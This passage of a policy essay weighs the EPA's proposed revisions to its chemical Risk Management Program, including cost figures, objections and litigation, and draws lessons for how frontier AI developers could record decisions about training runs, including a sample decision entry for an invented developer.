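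*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported about 31,000 public comments and said a final rule was likely in late 2026. On 24 September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, still described it as a proposal.

Until a final rule takes effect, the 2024 requirements remain law. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the requirement on safer alternatives, so there is little experience of how well it works. A new rule may not settle the matter. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) noted that industry, state governments and environmental groups had sued the EPA over each new version, and predicted more lawsuits over the next one.

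#### The objections

Williams Mullen, another law firm, reports that many critics of the 2024 rule thought workplace safety regulations already covered some of its requirements and that the EPA had gone beyond its powers. The EPA has now accepted several objections from companies and other commenters, or added its own.

Cost is the main one. The EPA puts the 2024 rule's total cost at about $257 million a year, including $169 million for adopting safer measures. Accidents at the sites that would have to adopt them cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. Analysis and adoption together would have to prevent about three-quarters of those losses to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

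This is a serious argument against forcing companies to adopt the measures, but a weaker one against making them write down their reasons. The initial analysis and the practicability assessment together cost about $46 million a year, less than a fifth of the total. A ten-year average is also a poor guide to disasters on the scale of Bhopal, because it counts their cost as zero if none happened in that decade.

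The EPA also argues that most of these sites are already safe, since 72% of them had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. But by the EPA's own figures, the 662 sites make up about 6% of those in the programme and had 27% of the accidents that affected people or property off-site. Part of this difference arises because a recent accident is one of the ways a site gets onto the list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) objects that serious incidents are still happening and that the rollback endangers workers and neighbours.

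Another objection to including a safer technology in the analysis is that it can shift risk by introducing hazards nobody had noticed. This is a weak reason to leave it out, because the analysis is where a company would have the best chance of noticing those hazards. The risk does give the company good reason to study the technology carefully before adopting it.

Some commenters complained that companies would have to document their responses to recommendations twice, because they already record them in their internal hazard reviews. The complaint is fair where a regulator can inspect those reviews, but frontier developers have no equivalent records that outsiders can routinely see.

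The EPA's most useful warning is that a team that has to justify every recommendation the company declines may stop calling its ideas recommendations. Staff at an AI developer could similarly learn not to suggest cancelling a training run. A standard form would reduce this problem by always listing forgoing the run as an option, so nobody would need the courage to propose it.

It is still uncertain whether such paperwork prevents accidents. In 2019 the EPA found that places with similar rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey, one of the main examples, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (at most two a year) to support a conclusion.

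#### Adapting the rule to a training run

The EPA wants to keep the part of the rule that fits frontier AI best. Owners of new processes would have to consider inherently safer design first, then passive, active and procedural measures, and document what they considered. The EPA argues that the best opportunity to adopt a safer design comes early in the design of a process. It also proposes to collect companies' reasons for not adopting safer designs, such as cost or technical infeasibility. A frontier training run is much more like a new process than an existing plant, since the developer can still change almost everything about it.

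A developer's list should begin with the option of not building a new model. None of the four strategies of inherently safer design includes deciding whether to make the product at all, so a developer that copied the EPA's list would start with a smaller or narrower model and never consider forgoing a new one.

For the invented developer, assuming equally safe rivals, the first entry could be quite short:

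> We considered forgoing this training run. We expect 0.018 harmful events a year if we forgo it and 0.060 if we train and release the model. We are going ahead because the model would provide *benefit*, which our existing models cannot provide. We estimated the rivals' share and risk by *method*. We would cancel the run if *finding*. *Name* made this decision on *date*, before we committed the computing power.

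In the entry, the developer must state that it is choosing the option with more than three times the expected harm, and name the benefit it thinks justifies the extra harm. A reviewer may disagree about the benefit, but can see what the developer decided and who is responsible for the decision.
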